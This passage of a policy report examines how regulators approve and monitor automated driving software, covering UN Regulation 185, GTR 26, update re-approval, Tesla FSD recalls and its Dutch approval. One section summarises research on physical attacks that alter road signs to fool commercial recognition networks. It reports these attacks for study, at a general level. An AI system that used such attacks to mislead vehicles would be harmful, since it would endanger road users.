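Abate's slides show how these rules apply to an update to machine-learned software. The car collects data while driving and reports findings to the manufacturer, which decides whether a finding would improve the software or concerns cybersecurity. If either is the case, the manufacturer develops and tests an update. It must also determine whether the change is relevant to type approval. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains that if it is, the identification number changes and the authority either extends the existing approval or grants a new one.

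Retraining therefore triggers a new approval only if it affects something the authority approved, and the manufacturer is the first to assess whether it does. This is reasonable for a fix to the seat-heating software. It is harder to apply to a driving policy, because retraining can change nearly all the weights at once. The car may then drive as before on most streets but very differently beside parked vans.

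A retrained driving policy might pass every official scenario but drive past vans at 24 mph instead of 20. WP.29's guidance on AI recommends that updates should not "significantly" modify certified functions unless certification resumes. If no regulation sets a safety margin beside vans, the manufacturer can argue that it has modified nothing that the authority certified. An authority could remove this doubt by basing the trigger for re-approval on behaviour. The manufacturer would run the old and new versions through the same large set of randomly drawn scenarios, and the update would need approval again if the average margin clearly fell, either overall or for one type of scenario.

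The authority would also have to repeat some of the comparisons itself, because a manufacturer that lies about an update's purpose can classify the update as irrelevant to approval. The identification number then stays the same, and nobody outside the company looks at the new version.

Zastrow noted in 2021 that national registration laws needed harmonising before manufacturers could update registered vehicles in ways that affect their approval. An approved correction to a dangerous driving policy could therefore reach drivers in some countries later than in others. For registered vehicles, an interpretation paper listed under GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* would require an identification number for every approval that the update process assesses, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for the approved system.

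### Altered signs and the limits of an audit

An attacker can mislead a car without touching its software by altering signs or markings, which can make a recognition network miss a real sign or detect one that isn't there. Most earlier studies of these attacks tested only academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale measurements on commercial systems. Some existing attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not carry over well to others, and overall success rates were much lower than expected.

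The study suggests that one reason may be a design common in commercial systems, which it calls spatial memorization. Judging by the name, the system remembers a detected sign over a stretch of road instead of judging each image afresh. Such a memory would make a sign harder to hide, because the car needs to recognise it only once, but it could also make a false sign persist longer. The results are reassuring about the average attack, but an attack fooled one model every time, so the owners of that model are still exposed.

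A cybersecurity audit under Regulation No. 155 examines whether the manufacturer looks for such risks, deals with them and responds to new ones. It doesn't set a maximum share of altered signs that a car may misread. Checking the identification number wouldn't reveal the attack either, because the car still runs the software the authority approved. When GRVA discussed the FIA's paper in January 2023, it assigned AI's cybersecurity risks to its working group on cybersecurity and updates, though OICA's expert objected that AI raised issues beyond cybersecurity. GRVA's session report, excerpted in the catalogue entry for the FIA Foundation paper, records both points.

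An authority could add a performance test to the audit. It would test the car with altered road signs from a confidential set that changes regularly, measuring how often the car misreads them and whether it still drives safely when it does. For example, a car might briefly miss a speed limit but still slow down for a parked van. If the test reveals a serious weakness, the manufacturer usually retrains the perception network, and must then show that the new version is no worse at recognising children.

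## The 2026 UN rules on automated driving systems

UN Regulations No. 155 and No. 156 cover how a manufacturer protects and updates its software, and No. 157 applies only to motorway-type roads. WP.29 had no rules for cars that drive themselves on residential streets until 24 June 2026, when it adopted two matching texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use the 1958 agreement's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is also open to countries with other systems, such as the United States.

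### Whom the texts bind, and from when

Regulation No. 185 will bind those parties to the 1958 agreement that apply the regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the EU, Japan and South Korea among those that use the agreement. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

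The Secretary-General sent the draft of Regulation No. 185 to the parties on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027. It won't bind a party that objects, or one that gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly one month after the June vote, which can't be right for Regulation No. 185 given the six-month objection period.

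GTR 26 was established on the day of the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that twelve parties to a separate 1998 agreement supported it, including China, the EU and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. But it places no direct duty on any manufacturer. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start its own process to put some or all of the text into national law. A party that finds it can't do so tells WP.29 why in writing.

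GTR 26 therefore takes effect country by country, if at all. China told GRVA in January that its national rule would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions. In July NHTSA began collecting comments, open until July 2027, on new voluntary guidance with chapters on safety cases and safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The duties closest to defensive driving

The central principle is that an ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, quoted more specific duties from the January draft in its comments to NHTSA. These duties probably survived, since the last changes before adoption mainly concerned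 numbering, fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

One requirement is that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance objects that this absolute wording makes no allowance for blocked sensors, unpredictable people or the physical limits of braking. The example of the child behind the van involves all three. The objection has some merit when the car could not have done better, but a careful driver slows down when the view is blocked, before anyone appears.

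Much depends on what counts as causing a collision. If the car passes the van at 30 mph and a child steps out, the manufacturer can argue that the child caused the collision. SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed guidance on the meaning of "cause", which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. If a car is involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's own tests, the manufacturer must find and explain the root cause. If the ADS contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the problem. After sale, the law of the country where the crash happened also matters. Even if the manufacturer successfully argues that the child caused the collision, the car may have been going faster than a competent and careful driver would.

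The system must also obey local traffic laws, according to the Alliance's comments. This requirement helps little at the van if the limit is 30 mph and the car is doing 30. The Alliance adds that American traffic laws differ between states and often call for judgement, so a federal standard can't simply incorporate them.

The rules also require automated driving systems to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. A strict reading could discourage slowing for a van when nobody is visible, because the driver behind has to slow too. Britain proposed guidance to prevent this reading. The guidance says it is normal for other road users to adjust their speed when a car joins a motorway, slows for traffic lights or waits to turn. Slowing beside a van isn't among the examples in GlobalAutoRegs' summary, but it seems to belong with them.

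In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Other experts replied that an annex already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, summarised the draft's driving duties for NHTSA. Its list includes detecting and responding to relevant objects, reacting properly to priority vehicles and preventing collisions, but it has no separate duty to anticipate. Regulation No. 157 does have a duty to anticipate, though it gives no figure for it. Under the 2026 texts, an assessor who wants the car to slow on an empty street would apparently have to rely on the word "careful".

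The list also contains no duty on energy use or emissions, and neither does NHTSA's outline of the draft. The environmental quality, one of the FIA's three, therefore appears to be missing from the driving requirements. The vehicle itself must still meet other regulations, about 90 of which WP.29 amended so that they also work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

### Checking one claim about the van

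Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a car that drives on residential streets, and claims the car can give way to a child who steps out half hidden by a parked van. As in the earlier calculation, she appears 1.5 metres from the car's path, and the car begins braking at 7 m/s² half a second later. The manufacturer assumes she moves at 1.5 m/s, which gives a maximum speed for the car of 7 m/s, or about 16 mph.

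The table shows how this claim is checked under Regulation No. 185. The texts set few numerical pass marks, so the last column shows how their general criteria apply to this example.

| Check | What it examines | Who judges | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management audit | Whether the company treats hidden pedestrians as a hazard and follows up problems | The approval authority | No such process, or staff who don't follow it |
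| Safety case | Whether 16 mph leaves an unreasonable risk | An independent reviewer, then the authority | An argument with a gap, or evidence that doesn't support it |
| Simulation | Whether simulated passes predict real ones | The authority | Results too unreliable to support the claim |
| Track test | Whether the car stops for a dummy | The manufacturer, and the authority if it runs its own test | Driving that contradicts the claim, or a collision without a convincing explanation and remedy |
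| Road test | How fast the car passes real vans | As on the track | Speeds above the claimed maximum |
| Data recorder | What the car did before an incident | The authority, using the stored data | Missing or unusable data |
| In-service report | Injuries, serious incidents and trends | The manufacturer reports and the authority reviews | A pattern whose frequency and severity make the risk unreasonable |

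Under GTR 26, each country decides who fills the authority's role. In the United States nobody does so before sale.

**The audit** examines the company and covers the whole life of the system. An auditor might ask to see how a report of a near miss beside a van reached the engineers, what they changed and who approved the change. The Alliance complains that the draft doesn't specify how often audits take place or set clear qualifications for auditors. The qualifications matter because an auditor who knows quality management but not machine learning might accept a record of retraining without asking whether the training data included any half-hidden children.

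**The safety case** has three layers: claims, the arguments for them and the evidence behind the arguments. For the van, it might run like this:

1. The claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk to people hidden by parked vehicles.
2. The argument is that the car never passes a van faster than 16 mph, and that at this speed it can avoid a child moving at 1.5 m/s.
3. The evidence consists of measurements of children's speeds, simulated passes, and track tests of the car's response time and brakes.

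An assessor should examine the assumption about the child's speed most closely. If the child moves at 2 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, the vehicle's safe speed falls to 8 mph and the case fails, even if every test result is accurate. The manufacturer would have to show that 1.5 m/s is a reasonable assumption, and the texts don't appear to give a figure.

The rules don't supply a model driver either. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Each manufacturer explains how it applies the concept, and no method ranks above another. One company could use a simulated driver and another a panel of driving instructors, and they could choose different speeds for the same van.

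The safety case also has to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed judging coverage by the surroundings, the skills the system needs, the type of scenario and the traffic rules involved, including how these depend on each other. If coverage were judged on each separately, a company could pass by testing pedestrians in plain view and vans without pedestrians, but never a child behind a van.

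An independent reviewer must check the safety case, but the Alliance notes that the draft doesn't specify whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer. The Alliance favours allowing internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation. It also warns that the documents could become evidence in American lawsuits. Manufacturers may therefore hesitate to write down that their car would hit a running child, even though an assessor needs to know this.

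### Testing the simulator and the car

Authorities must assess the simulator as well as its results. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that people must understand a simulation's limits before they rely on it. The obvious way to assess a simulator is to run the same scenario in it and on a track, then compare the results.

A small error in the simulator can change the estimated safe speed considerably. Suppose its camera images are cleaner than real ones, so the software recognises the half-hidden child 0.3 seconds sooner than it would on the street. The real delay before braking is then 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5, and the safe speed drops from 16 mph to about 6. Thousands of simulated passes at 16 mph without a collision would not reveal the error, because every pass would use the same unrealistically clean images.

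The Alliance considers the credibility requirements far too prescriptive because they cover even the qualifications of individual simulation staff. It would prefer authorities to focus on whether the outputs are reliable. That priority seems right, because a well-qualified engineer can still build a simulator with unrealistically clean images, but staff records may help an assessor work out why a simulator's results are wrong.

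The authority may then run its own tests, which the texts call confirmatory testing. Each country can decide whether to use them. Guidance proposed by the Commission would let the assessor choose scenarios based on the manufacturer's claims and test the system inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions it was designed for. The tests can also be virtual.

The result can depend on which scenario the assessor chooses. Approaching the van at 16 mph, the car with the real delay of 0.8 seconds stops with almost 3 metres to spare if the dummy steps out 12 metres ahead, but hits the dummy at about 9 mph if it steps out 8 metres ahead. An assessor who tried only the longer distance would confirm a false claim, whereas one who understood the safety case would calculate where the car has the least room and test there.

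A road test can show how the car drives when no child runs out, though it can't include a child who does. If the car passes 40 vans in a day and exceeds 16 mph at five of them, its driving contradicts its safety case, even if nobody was endangered. The road test is the part of the process that comes closest to testing defensive driving. The Commission also proposed that trials involving people should include a realistic range of users, not just engineers. Its proposed guidance would encourage but not require manufacturers to explain how they chose the number of participants.

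### What the authority learns after sale

Vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving, so investigators can see what the system did. In a paper on heavy vehicles, OICA and CLEPA argue that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for recording driving data over time and that a detected collision is more reliable, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If only a collision triggers the recording, a lorry could repeatedly pass vans too fast to stop for someone stepping out, and leave no such record as long as it didn't crash.

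The manufacturer must also report what happens in service. Consumer Reports describes three types of report: prompt notifications of critical events, short-term reports on critical and significant events, and periodic reports on trends. The reporting thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and a vehicle that has to be towed. The Alliance objects that the injury threshold could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car may need a tow after minor damage to a sensor.

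For defensive driving, unreported incidents are the more serious problem. A near miss beside the van injures nobody and needs no tow truck, so it would reach the authority only if the company treated it as part of a trend. Consumer Reports also points out that crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven, which it wants companies to report.

In October 2026 the European Commission presented indicators that could catch problems earlier. It tested them on SHRP2, a set of American recordings of everyday driving that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. At telling crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Both scores are good, but these indicators work only when there is something ahead to measure. On the approach to the van the road is empty, so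 the distance looks ideal until the child appears. An authority would need a separate indicator for this case, such as speed relative to how far the car can see.

SAE also proposed that a fault or weakness in service should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. That is sensible for a car that occasionally stops too far from the kerb. But a failure to anticipate a hidden child will be rare and extremely severe, and the guidance doesn't appear to include a figure for weighing frequency against severity.

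### What the rules mean for learned systems

The texts are meant to be technology neutral, so the claim about the van must pass the same checks whether engineers wrote the speed rule or a network learned it. The draft did include a statement on AI, which the industry proposed clarifying in December 2025, though the catalogue entry for CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025) gives only a title, date and sponsors.

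A car that modified itself in use would be hard to reconcile with a safety case, because the authority reviews a claim about a particular system. If the car learned to pass vans at 20 mph after a month of empty pavements, the claim of 16 mph would be false, and nobody would have reviewed the new behaviour. The manufacturer could avoid this by setting a fixed speed limit that the learning part cannot change, much like the safety filters described earlier, and basing its claim on that limit.

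Crashes can be hard to explain even when a system stays fixed after approval. Japan told the working group in October 2026 that end-to-end systems make it hard to reproduce behaviour and find the root cause of a crash. SAE's guidance on collisions relies on such root-cause analysis. A manufacturer might know that its network braked late for the half-hidden child but be unable to explain why. It could retrain the network and show that it now brakes in time in the same scene, but this would be weak evidence that it would do so with other children and other vans. Japan proposed to identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then draft amendments.

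Later that month, the Netherlands instead proposed an AI management system, a further layer of company processes covering data, model development, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid both AI-specific test procedures and re-approval of model updates. It would make frequent updates easier, including those that fix dangerous behaviour. But without re-approval, the authority might learn only from accident reports that a new model passes vans faster than the previous one did.

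### The EU and UK rules

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission (2022) adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Manufacturers could register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) added requirements for automated valet parking so that the limit could be lifted for cars that park themselves. The rules for these cars are much closer to the FIA's demands than the UN texts are. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, must always keep a safe distance and must adapt its speed "in an anticipatory manner". It must avoid all collisions with people who cross its path, and the tests include moving objects hidden from view. It must also minimise its environmental impact by planning an efficient route. One weakness is that the manufacturer sets the safe distance and names the "smallest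 relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A car that can't detect toddlers could therefore have an easier test than one that can, unless the approval authority, which sets the pass marks, intervenes.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for judging self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without those vehicles. The first aim is close to the UN standard. The second concerns overall road safety, so automated cars could achieve it by preventing many motorway crashes even if they drove past parked vans no better than people do. The Act sets no safe speed or distance, so the statement would have to be far more specific than these aims before a tester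 could use it to fail a car for how it passes a parked van.

### Fixed pass marks or an assessor's judgement

Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Consumer Reports and the Alliance both objected that nobody can measure a car against a competent and careful driver without objective criteria.

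Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about the remedy. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to check each safety case, because otherwise the case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer approves itself. The Alliance wants measurable criteria in the long run and would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until they exist. But unreasonable risk is no easier to measure. Two assessors could both read the text correctly and still disagree about whether 16 mph beside a van is reasonable.

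Differences between assessors matter beyond their own country because the 1958 agreement requires other countries to recognise an approval. When Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive an approval, Britain replied that they applied only to those that grant one. A manufacturer could therefore look for the least demanding authority. The Alliance claims that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the text requires. It has an interest in avoiding such assessments, but a shortage of expertise is plausible for a process this new.

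Britain also found gaps in the text of Regulation No. 185. A paper from September 2026 lists requirements that have no specific assessment method, which leaves assessors to devise their own. It also lists assessment methods that don't correspond to any requirement.

Defenders of the approach can reply that manufacturers learn to pass fixed tests, as Volkswagen did deliberately and as developers of learned systems can do by accident. An assessor with discretion can move the test dummy, use a different van or test the weakest point in the safety case. Flexible rules also leave room for new designs. AAMVA (2026), the association of American vehicle-licensing authorities, supported the draft's focus on performance rather than prescriptive requirements.

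This is a good argument against fixed scenarios, but not against fixed pass marks. Volkswagen could cheat because its software detected when a car was being tested, and knowing the emissions limit alone would not have helped the company. WP.29 could publish the assumptions behind a safe speed, for example that a child moves at 2 m/s and may appear 1.5 metres from the car's path, and still let the assessor choose the street, the van and the timing. A manufacturer that tuned its car to those assumptions everywhere would have built a more careful car. Agreeing on the numbers for every kind of street would be harder, so it would be more realistic to start with a few common hazards.

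### The interpretation document and planned amendments

WP.29's experts have drafted an interpretation document to help authorities apply the texts consistently. It gives explanations and examples but can't add obligations. GRVA sent it to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation No. 185 could therefore be in force for several weeks before the guidance is official. Some countries had wanted to finish the guidance sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

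According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA has also set up workshops on how the rules work in practice, and a task force where experts will exchange information about scenarios. If one authority found that a car failed to recognise children in dark coats, others could then test for the same fault.

The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029. Its topics include remote assistance, safety cases, updates and the recognition of approvals between countries. Britain and its approval authority are considering approving the driving system separately from the vehicle. This would spare a supplier from repeating the same assessment for every model. But the safe speed depends on the brakes as well as the software, so a speed that is safe for a small car might be too high for a loaded delivery van with the same system.

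Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed changes to how a car hands control back to a person. The system would have to keep the vehicle under safe control until the handover was complete, and could take over again if the person wasn't controlling it safely. Without such a rule, a car might start a handover as it approached the van, leaving neither the software nor the driver fully in charge when the child stepped out.

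The group's agenda for December 2026 includes end-to-end systems and how to assess the competent and careful driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Intermediate drafts of the amendments are due by January 2028.

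## Tesla's rolling stops and driving profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can do most of the driving on motorways and city streets, but in the cars Tesla sells to the public, the human driver remains responsible. That makes it a driver assistance system, so the UN rules of June 2026 don't apply to it. Even though the driver is responsible, American and European regulators have had to decide whether the software may break a traffic law if the driver chooses a setting that allows it.

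### A setting for rolling through stop signs

In October 2020 Tesla sent a test version of FSD to a limited group of owners. It included a "rolling stop" function for all-way stops, the American junctions where every driver has to stop before crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed, lists the conditions for a car to cross without stopping:

1. The function was enabled in the FSD profile settings.
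2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car would stop completely, so Tesla had built some caution into a function that broke the law. At 5.6 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops within 1.7 metres. According to Insurance Journal (2022), Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues".

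Like a safety filter, conditions 4 and 5 protect only people the car detects. A full stop gives the cameras and the driver more time to detect a cyclist, and it takes a few seconds and very little energy.

NHTSA discussed the rolling-stop function with Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022, and Tesla decided on a recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla disabled the function with an over-the-air software update, so no owner had to visit a garage. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* describes the recall as proactive, although it followed the two meetings with NHTSA.

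Rolling stops were easy to forbid. The law requires a full stop, so nobody had to agree on a safe margin or wait for enough crashes to calculate a rate. The function also had a name, a setting and a written list of conditions. Tesla could switch it off without changing how the car behaved elsewhere, and an inspector could check the repair at a few stop signs. Even so, cars had been using the function on public roads for 15 months.

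### Recalls when there is no setting to remove

NHTSA acts only after a vehicle is sold, by investigating suspected defects and pressing the manufacturer for a recall. It did this again in January 2023, when it told Tesla that FSD's behaviour raised concerns in four kinds of road situation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) records that the agency asked Tesla to file a recall notice, and that the two then met several times to discuss Tesla's proposed updates.

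That recall covered 362,758 vehicles. According to Fortune (2023), the problems included driving straight from a turn-only lane, not always following speed limits and not coming to a complete stop. A year after Tesla disabled the rolling-stop function, the regulator was again concerned about cars that didn't stop fully.

In 2024 Tesla replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with an end-to-end neural network trained on video of human driving. No single setting in the network produces a rolling stop, but the network can learn the behaviour if drivers in the training videos roll through stop signs at empty junctions. Tesla could remove those videos and retrain the network, or add a separate rule that stops the car at every stop sign it detects. Retraining might also change how the car drives elsewhere, and the rule would fail whenever the car missed a sign.

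An authority can still check the result. If cars stop fully at 30,000 randomly chosen stop signs, it can be 95% confident that they fail at fewer than about one in 10,000. A fleet of 50,000 cars, each meeting one stop sign a day, would supply enough stops in a day. The authority would need video or a reliable map of the signs as well as the cars' own records, because a car that failed to detect a sign would not record that it should have stopped.

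### The federal investigation of traffic violations

NHTSA opened an investigation on 7 October 2025 into whether FSD breaks traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) puts the number of vehicles covered at 2,882,566. The agency had 58 reports of incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most concerned the following behaviour, and some reports involved more than one kind:

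| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports required by a federal order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a red light, not stopping fully or misreading the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or trying to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane meant for going straight on | 6 | 4 | 1 |

These figures suggest that the 2023 repair did not remove a behaviour as completely as the 2022 update removed a function. They don't prove that the repair failed, because although driving straight on from a turn-only lane appears in both cases, it may have become rarer. The figures also don't give an error rate, since some owners rarely use FSD and many who see it make a mistake never complain.

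Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had since taken action there. An inspector would need to test similar junctions too, because if Tesla had only corrected its map of Joppa, for example, its cars could still make the same mistake elsewhere.

By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with FSD switched on, which would allow NHTSA to calculate a rate per mile. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the car perceived and whether this conflicted with its map. Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to reply, and could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation if it failed to answer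 fully.

The request appears to be the latest published step, which would mean the case is still at the preliminary stage. In April 2026 the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, still described it as under way. NHTSA has moved a separate investigation, into FSD's performance in sun glare, fog and other poor visibility, to the next stage. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, that step means the agency has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. In October 2026 NHTSA also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones.

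### Can the driver intervene in time?

NHTSA accepts that a driver using FSD is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Its investigation therefore focuses on whether the car acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no chance to prevent a violation. Some complaints alleged that FSD gave no warning before acting. In some crashes, it appeared to stop at a red light and then drive into the junction.

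If a car waiting at a red light starts to accelerate at 2 m/s², a driver who takes the National Safety Council's 2.5 seconds to start braking would stop it about 8 metres past the line, probably in the path of crossing traffic. A driver who reacts within one second would stop it after 1.3 metres. Supervising drivers can correct this mistake only if they are ready for it, and a system that stops correctly at hundreds of red lights gives them little reason to stay ready.

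The same problem affects defensive driving. If FSD passes the parked van at 30 mph, an attentive driver can see the speed and brake early, but many drivers will assume the software has judged the risk. Once the child steps out, the driver may have no time to intervene.

### Driving profiles and other people's safety

Recent American versions of FSD let the driver choose a profile. The most cautious is Sloth. Mad Max, which Tesla added in October 2025, drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others.

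There is a reasonable case for offering a choice. Ordinary cruise control already lets drivers set the speed and often the following distance, and a driver who is responsible for the car should have some say in how it moves. Drivers may also press the accelerator or switch the system off if it feels too timid.

A driving profile can reduce the safety margin of a child behind a parked van or the driver in front, neither of whom chose it. The person who did choose it may not know by how much, because the "Mad Max" profile doesn't specify a following distance in seconds or a speed for passing a parked van, and in a learned system a profile's effect could vary from street to street.

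The rolling-stop recall settled the clearest case. Owners had to enable that function, but the update removed it for everyone. A profile that only shortens gaps may not break any specific traffic law, so the regulator would need to set a minimum gap that no profile could override, as it would for a following distance learned from the owner. Testers would then have to test every profile, since a good result in Sloth would be little evidence of how the car drives in Mad Max.

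### UN Regulation No. 171 and the Dutch approval

UN Regulation No. 171 is the relevant rule for type approval in Europe. It covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed for long periods while the driver remains responsible. European authorities had already approved hands-off systems from BMW and Ford (Electrek, 2026).

In January 2026 GRVA endorsed a further set of changes to the regulation, the 02 series, which would expand what these systems may do. ETSC objects to assistance systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel or that start manoeuvres themselves. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) cites American research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents more crashes than emergency braking and lane-departure prevention already do. It also cites American crash investigators, who found that overreliance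 on assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026, before those changes took effect. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the approval was under Regulation No. 171 and involved more than 400 requirements. RDW relied on an exemption in EU law for new technology to cover functions outside the existing rules. heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands.

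Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grasp it immediately. According to RDW's statement in Blik op Nieuws' *RDW staat 'zelfrijdende' Tesla toe op Nederlandse wegen*, sensors check drivers' eyes and hands, and the system warns inattentive drivers and can eventually lock them out temporarily. RDW also stresses that the American and European versions are not comparable, so American incident counts can't be applied directly to European cars. ETSC nevertheless asked whether RDW had known about the American investigations and what it had done about them.

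### The evidence behind the approval

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW self-published safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister declined to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) later reported that internal emails showed Tesla pressuring RDW during its assessment.

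RDW denies that the data were misleading or that it relied on Tesla's word. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. Its experts also reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis, which compared test cars using FSD in Europe with recent Teslas that lacked it but met European safety rules. This comparison is fairer than one with older cars and directly relevant to ETSC's question about benefits beyond the mandatory safety systems. But if trained staff supervised the test cars, ordinary owners might not achieve the same results. RDW has not published the full evidence, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval.

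In April, RDW said the system was safer than other driver assistance systems because it strictly monitors the driver. In June, RDW made the more cautious claim that the system was "at least as safe".

RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Dutch cars with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". It didn't define a relevant incident or make clear whether FSD was switched on for the whole distance. At the American rate of one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of 0.2 deaths over that distance. A fleet with five times that death rate would still have a better than one-in-three chance of recording none. The monthly reports that RDW decided to require instead of annual ones are more useful for detecting a change after an update, provided they include near misses and driver interventions.

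### How far the car may exceed the speed limit

The Dutch approval originally let drivers set a speed margin of up to 50% above the limit. RDW said the margin was meant to let the system deviate from the limit when safety and traffic flow required it. That could make sense when joining fast motorway traffic, but the margin also allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h street, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*.

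Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead in that street, and the car starts braking at 7 m/s² after half a second:

| Speed margin | Speed (km/h) | Stopping distance (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 9.1 | Stops 2.9 m short |
| 10% | 33 | 10.6 | Stops 1.4 m short |
| 50% | 45 | 17.4 | Hits her at about 31 km/h |

With the largest margin, the car would still be travelling faster than the speed limit when it hit her.

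ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the EU to reject the speed offset and another speed-related function. In October, Germany got Tesla to agree to a maximum offset of 10%, then promised to support rapid approval across the EU. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that RDW approved the lower maximum on 3 November at Tesla's request. The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default. Tesla also replaced the name FSD with Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany called the old name somewhat misleading.

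Like the rolling stop, the speed margin was an explicit setting, so RDW could limit it without knowing how the neural network worked. The new maximum still doesn't require the car to slow down beside a van. Assuming a running child, as before, the safe speed there was about 8 mph (13 km/h), far below the speed limit even with no margin added.

By November, nine other EU countries, including Belgium, Denmark and Czechia, had accepted the Dutch approval. France was still testing the system. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

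## Waymo: fleet evidence, school buses and more assertive driving

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so no human on board can correct the mistakes of its automated driving system. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. This is the largest public record of driverless operation. It shows fairly well how often the cars crash, but much less clearly whether they drive defensively.

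### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

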